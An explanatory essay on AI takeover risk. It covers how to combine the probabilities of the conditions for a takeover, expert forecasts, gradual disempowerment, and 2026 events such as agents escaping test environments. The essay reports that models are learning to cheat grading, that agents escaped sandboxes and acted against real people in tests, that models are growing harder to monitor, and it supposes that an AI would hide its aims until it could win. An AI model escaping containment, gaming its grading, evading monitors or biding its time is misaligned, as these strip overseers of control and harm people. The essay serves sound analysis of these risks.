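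The conditions for an AI takeover are correlated too, because they depend heavily on how far a superintelligence would outclass people. Suppose it is equally likely to be vastly better at strategy or only slightly better, and each of the last three conditions has a 90% chance in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. The chance that all three hold is then half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. Multiplying their average chances of 50% would give only 12.5%. An AI that has already escaped from a well-guarded laboratory is probably one of the very capable ones, so its chance of gaining force is well above the average.

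Multiplying probabilities can also make the risk look too high. Suppose half of all superintelligences would seek power and people would give half of all superintelligences wide access. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of a power-seeking AI with wide access. But if tests usually revealed which ones sought power, people might give wide access to 10% of those and 90% of the others, and the chance would be 5%.

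An AI may also have several ways to win, such as forging orders, recruiting a general or waiting until the army depends on it. If every route needs the first two conditions plus three more of its own, and each condition independently has a 50% chance of being met, a single route has about a 3% chance of working. With four routes, the chance that at least one works rises to about 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want researchers to examine alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities before making claims about the overall risk. They give no overall probability.

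### What do the experts' estimates measure?

The table compares estimates from two discussions that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026 with those in LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events. Patel's first discussion, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), is an interview with Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, once headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The second, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

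| Who | What the estimate is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An AI takeover within a year | About 10%, and significantly more if developers go full speed ahead |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | AI improving itself until it surpasses every human expert, before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Erdil | The same | 10–20% |
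| Surveyed experts | AI on sale before 2100 that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80%, most likely around 2050 if it happens |
| Surveyed superforecasters | The same | 80%, most likely around 2047 if it happens |

Only Christiano's first figure covers a takeover, and the others mostly concern the first condition. A week earlier, he had opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots". Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A constant risk of 10% a year would come to about 27% over three years.

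Christiano's two figures roughly imply how likely he thinks the other conditions are. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving, then a 10% risk of takeover means the remaining four conditions have about a 30% chance of all coming true, or about 74% each if they are equally likely. He puts the risk well above 10% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, which would make the implied figures higher still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his estimate for that case as a 50% chance of disaster.

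On the second condition, he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He thinks no current approach on its own has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

Christiano's view of the timing has changed most. In an earlier interview, summarized in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Mowshowitz writes that apart from the dates, Christiano's picture is close to the one he might have drawn ten years ago. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he changed his mind partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano said he was speaking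 as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could improve very quickly without more chips or data. In this scenario, AI systems would find ways to use existing chips more efficiently, which would produce better systems that could find further improvements. Erdil describes the result as something like ten years of progress in six months, but he thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to give it a high probability.

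The outcome depends on whether research speeds up faster than new discoveries become harder to make. If AI systems take six months to double their ability and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 27 months. If each later doubling takes 25% more time instead, ten doublings take more than 16 years. A modest difference in the trend would therefore change the time a government had to prepare by more than a decade.

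Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Unless the companies slow down substantially, he expects that people will probably lose control and misaligned systems will be in charge within a couple of years. Erdil's median date for AI that can do all human work is 2040. They also disagree about the second condition. Current systems mostly seem to treat people well, but Kokotajlo and Erdil differ on how much this tells us about much more powerful ones. Still, Patel found that they agreed on more than he expected, including that even the lower estimate is high enough for society to need a plan.

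Other people doubt the timing because of their experience with AI at work. When the podcaster Patel said that he expected superintelligence by 2030, one reader replied that he used AI "in and day out" in a real job and saw nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that models lack some basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. His forecast therefore depends on AI developing abilities it doesn't have yet.

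### What the survey leaves open

The survey's dates look much later than Christiano's, partly because they are for a different milestone. The survey's AI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It also has to be on sale, so a system able to overthrow a government wouldn't count if an AI company had it in its own data centre but didn't sell it.

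The median years also assume that such an AI arrives before 2100, which the experts give an 80% chance. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. Even if the experts are right, a government that needs ten years to replace its cryptography can't safely ignore a 20% chance within thirteen years.

The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI is improving. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that managed tasks of 3.1 hours. Just over 57% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but someone can expect AI to be good on balance and still see a serious risk of takeover.

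Individual forecasters change their minds quickly too. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues don't settle on a probability for loss of control. They trace the disagreement to different views about AI's future abilities, behaviour and deployment, which correspond roughly to the first three conditions. Some sceptics think AI will never have the necessary abilities. Others doubt the later conditions because they think monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the fourth, because they doubt that intelligence turns easily into power.

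### Losing control without a fight

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes institutions handing over one function after another to AI until people no longer have much influence over them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies have to attract workers and customers, and states have to keep taxpayers, officials and soldiers reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

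Taxes are one example. A government that raises 80% of its revenue from wages can't afford a long general strike, but one that raises 5% from wages and most of the rest from the profits of AI companies can. Elections might continue, but the government would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

Officials could keep their legal powers and still lose control of decisions, even if nobody forges an order or takes over a weapon. For example, a minister who can properly study 20 decisions a day can check all of her department's decisions if it makes 20 a day. If AI lets it make 2,000, she can check only 1%. The rest still go out in her name, and she has the right to overrule any of them, but she doesn't know which ones are wrong.

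Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and the same applies to countries. The winners can then spend their profits persuading politicians and the public to allow more automation. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an intermediate stage, in which people working with AI assistants compete against people working alone. If those with assistants are more efficient but their work reflects their own values less well, important work could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone.

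### How the two accounts differ

Gradual disempowerment needs fewer of the five conditions. AI has to be cheaper or better than people at most work, but it doesn't have to be superintelligent. It also doesn't have to seek power, escape or fight, because people hand power over for ordinary commercial reasons. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its developer intends would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

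Gradual takeover depends on assumptions that sudden takeover doesn't. Competition has to keep pushing in the same direction for years, and people have to fail to reverse course when they dislike the results, despite having plenty of time. In a sudden takeover, AI gets so far ahead that people have no time to react.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual accounts are implausible because they include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They leave out strikes, political movements and other conflicts that might slow or redirect the use of AI. Borrowing a metaphor from the history of military technology, he says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider that people might notice and resist, but they argue that economic, political and cultural pressures would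 reinforce one another and weaken the resistance. Governments have already begun writing new laws on AI, so Jedlička seems right that people won't stay passive, but this doesn't show that their resistance will be strong enough.

It is also hard to know when gradual disempowerment has happened. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that the idea still lacks a clear formal definition, even for military AI. People might not notice small losses of control until they had given up the authority to reverse them. The paper suggests tracking measurements over several years. An army could record how often officers overrule its AI and whether they still perform well without it. But if officers overruled the AI less often, it could be because they had stopped paying attention or because the AI had improved.

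Another objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners still have power, and the danger is that a few people control everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the systems would do too much, too quickly, for their owners to oversee. This is plausible for a large economy, but less so for an owner who wants only a few important things and can tell whether she is getting them.

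Critics of the sudden takeover scenario argue that it requires many things to go wrong in quick succession, and that weaker AI systems would probably try and fail first, which would warn people. People who find the scenario plausible reply that a capable AI would wait until it could win. That possibility makes the scenario hard to test, because a year without a takeover attempt could mean either that AI is safe or that it is waiting. Researchers can still look for indirect evidence, such as whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them.

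Jedlička also thinks both kinds of scenario neglect what people do because they expect a superintelligence. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a sound bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A state that believed its rival was months from superintelligence might bomb the rival's data centres, whether or not the belief was true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by people's expectations. Such an upheaval could badly weaken a government before any AI had tried to.

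The two accounts can also combine. If a government has already handed much of its work to AI, the third condition will almost certainly be met, and shutting the AI down would do much more damage. A reader who thinks sudden takeover is unlikely today might therefore consider it more likely in ten years, even if AI's abilities barely improve.

### Which events of 2026 should change an estimate?

An event should raise someone's estimate of the chance of a takeover only if it was more likely in a world heading for one than in a safe world. A reader who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If an event is twice as likely in the dangerous world, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If it is equally likely in both, the estimate should stay at 10%, however alarming the event is.

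The mathematical results should raise most people's estimates of how likely the first condition is, because they came much sooner than many forecasters expected. However, AI can practise proving theorems more easily than overthrowing governments, since a computer can check each attempted proof. The cyber test in which AI broke into the hardest network AISI had built should also raise most people's estimates for the fourth condition, although nobody was defending that network.

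Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that tests for AISI suggest frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In the summer, AI agents broke out of tests and reached real computer systems. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. These findings weaken the sceptics' argument that monitoring would catch a dangerous AI in time, so they should raise estimates for the third and fifth conditions.

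Weak security at AI companies adds to the concern. Constantin reports that, according to Christiano, "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' research on algorithms. Christiano thinks fixing this would take at least several months. Until then, if a company slowed down for safety, someone else might steal its methods and carry on.

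Institutions did react, however. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how they designed them. They resumed most testing at the end of September. OpenAI also paused work on its most capable models in September, and its escaped agent apparently did not resist being stopped. These responses should lower estimates for the fifth condition only a little, because they came after the agents had got out, and pausing tests for a few weeks is far less disruptive than shutting down a country's data centres.

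The disagreement about the first condition may narrow soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo's estimate should fall considerably if companies haven't automated AI research by the end of 2028, and Erdil's should rise if they automate it next year and progress then speeds up several times over.
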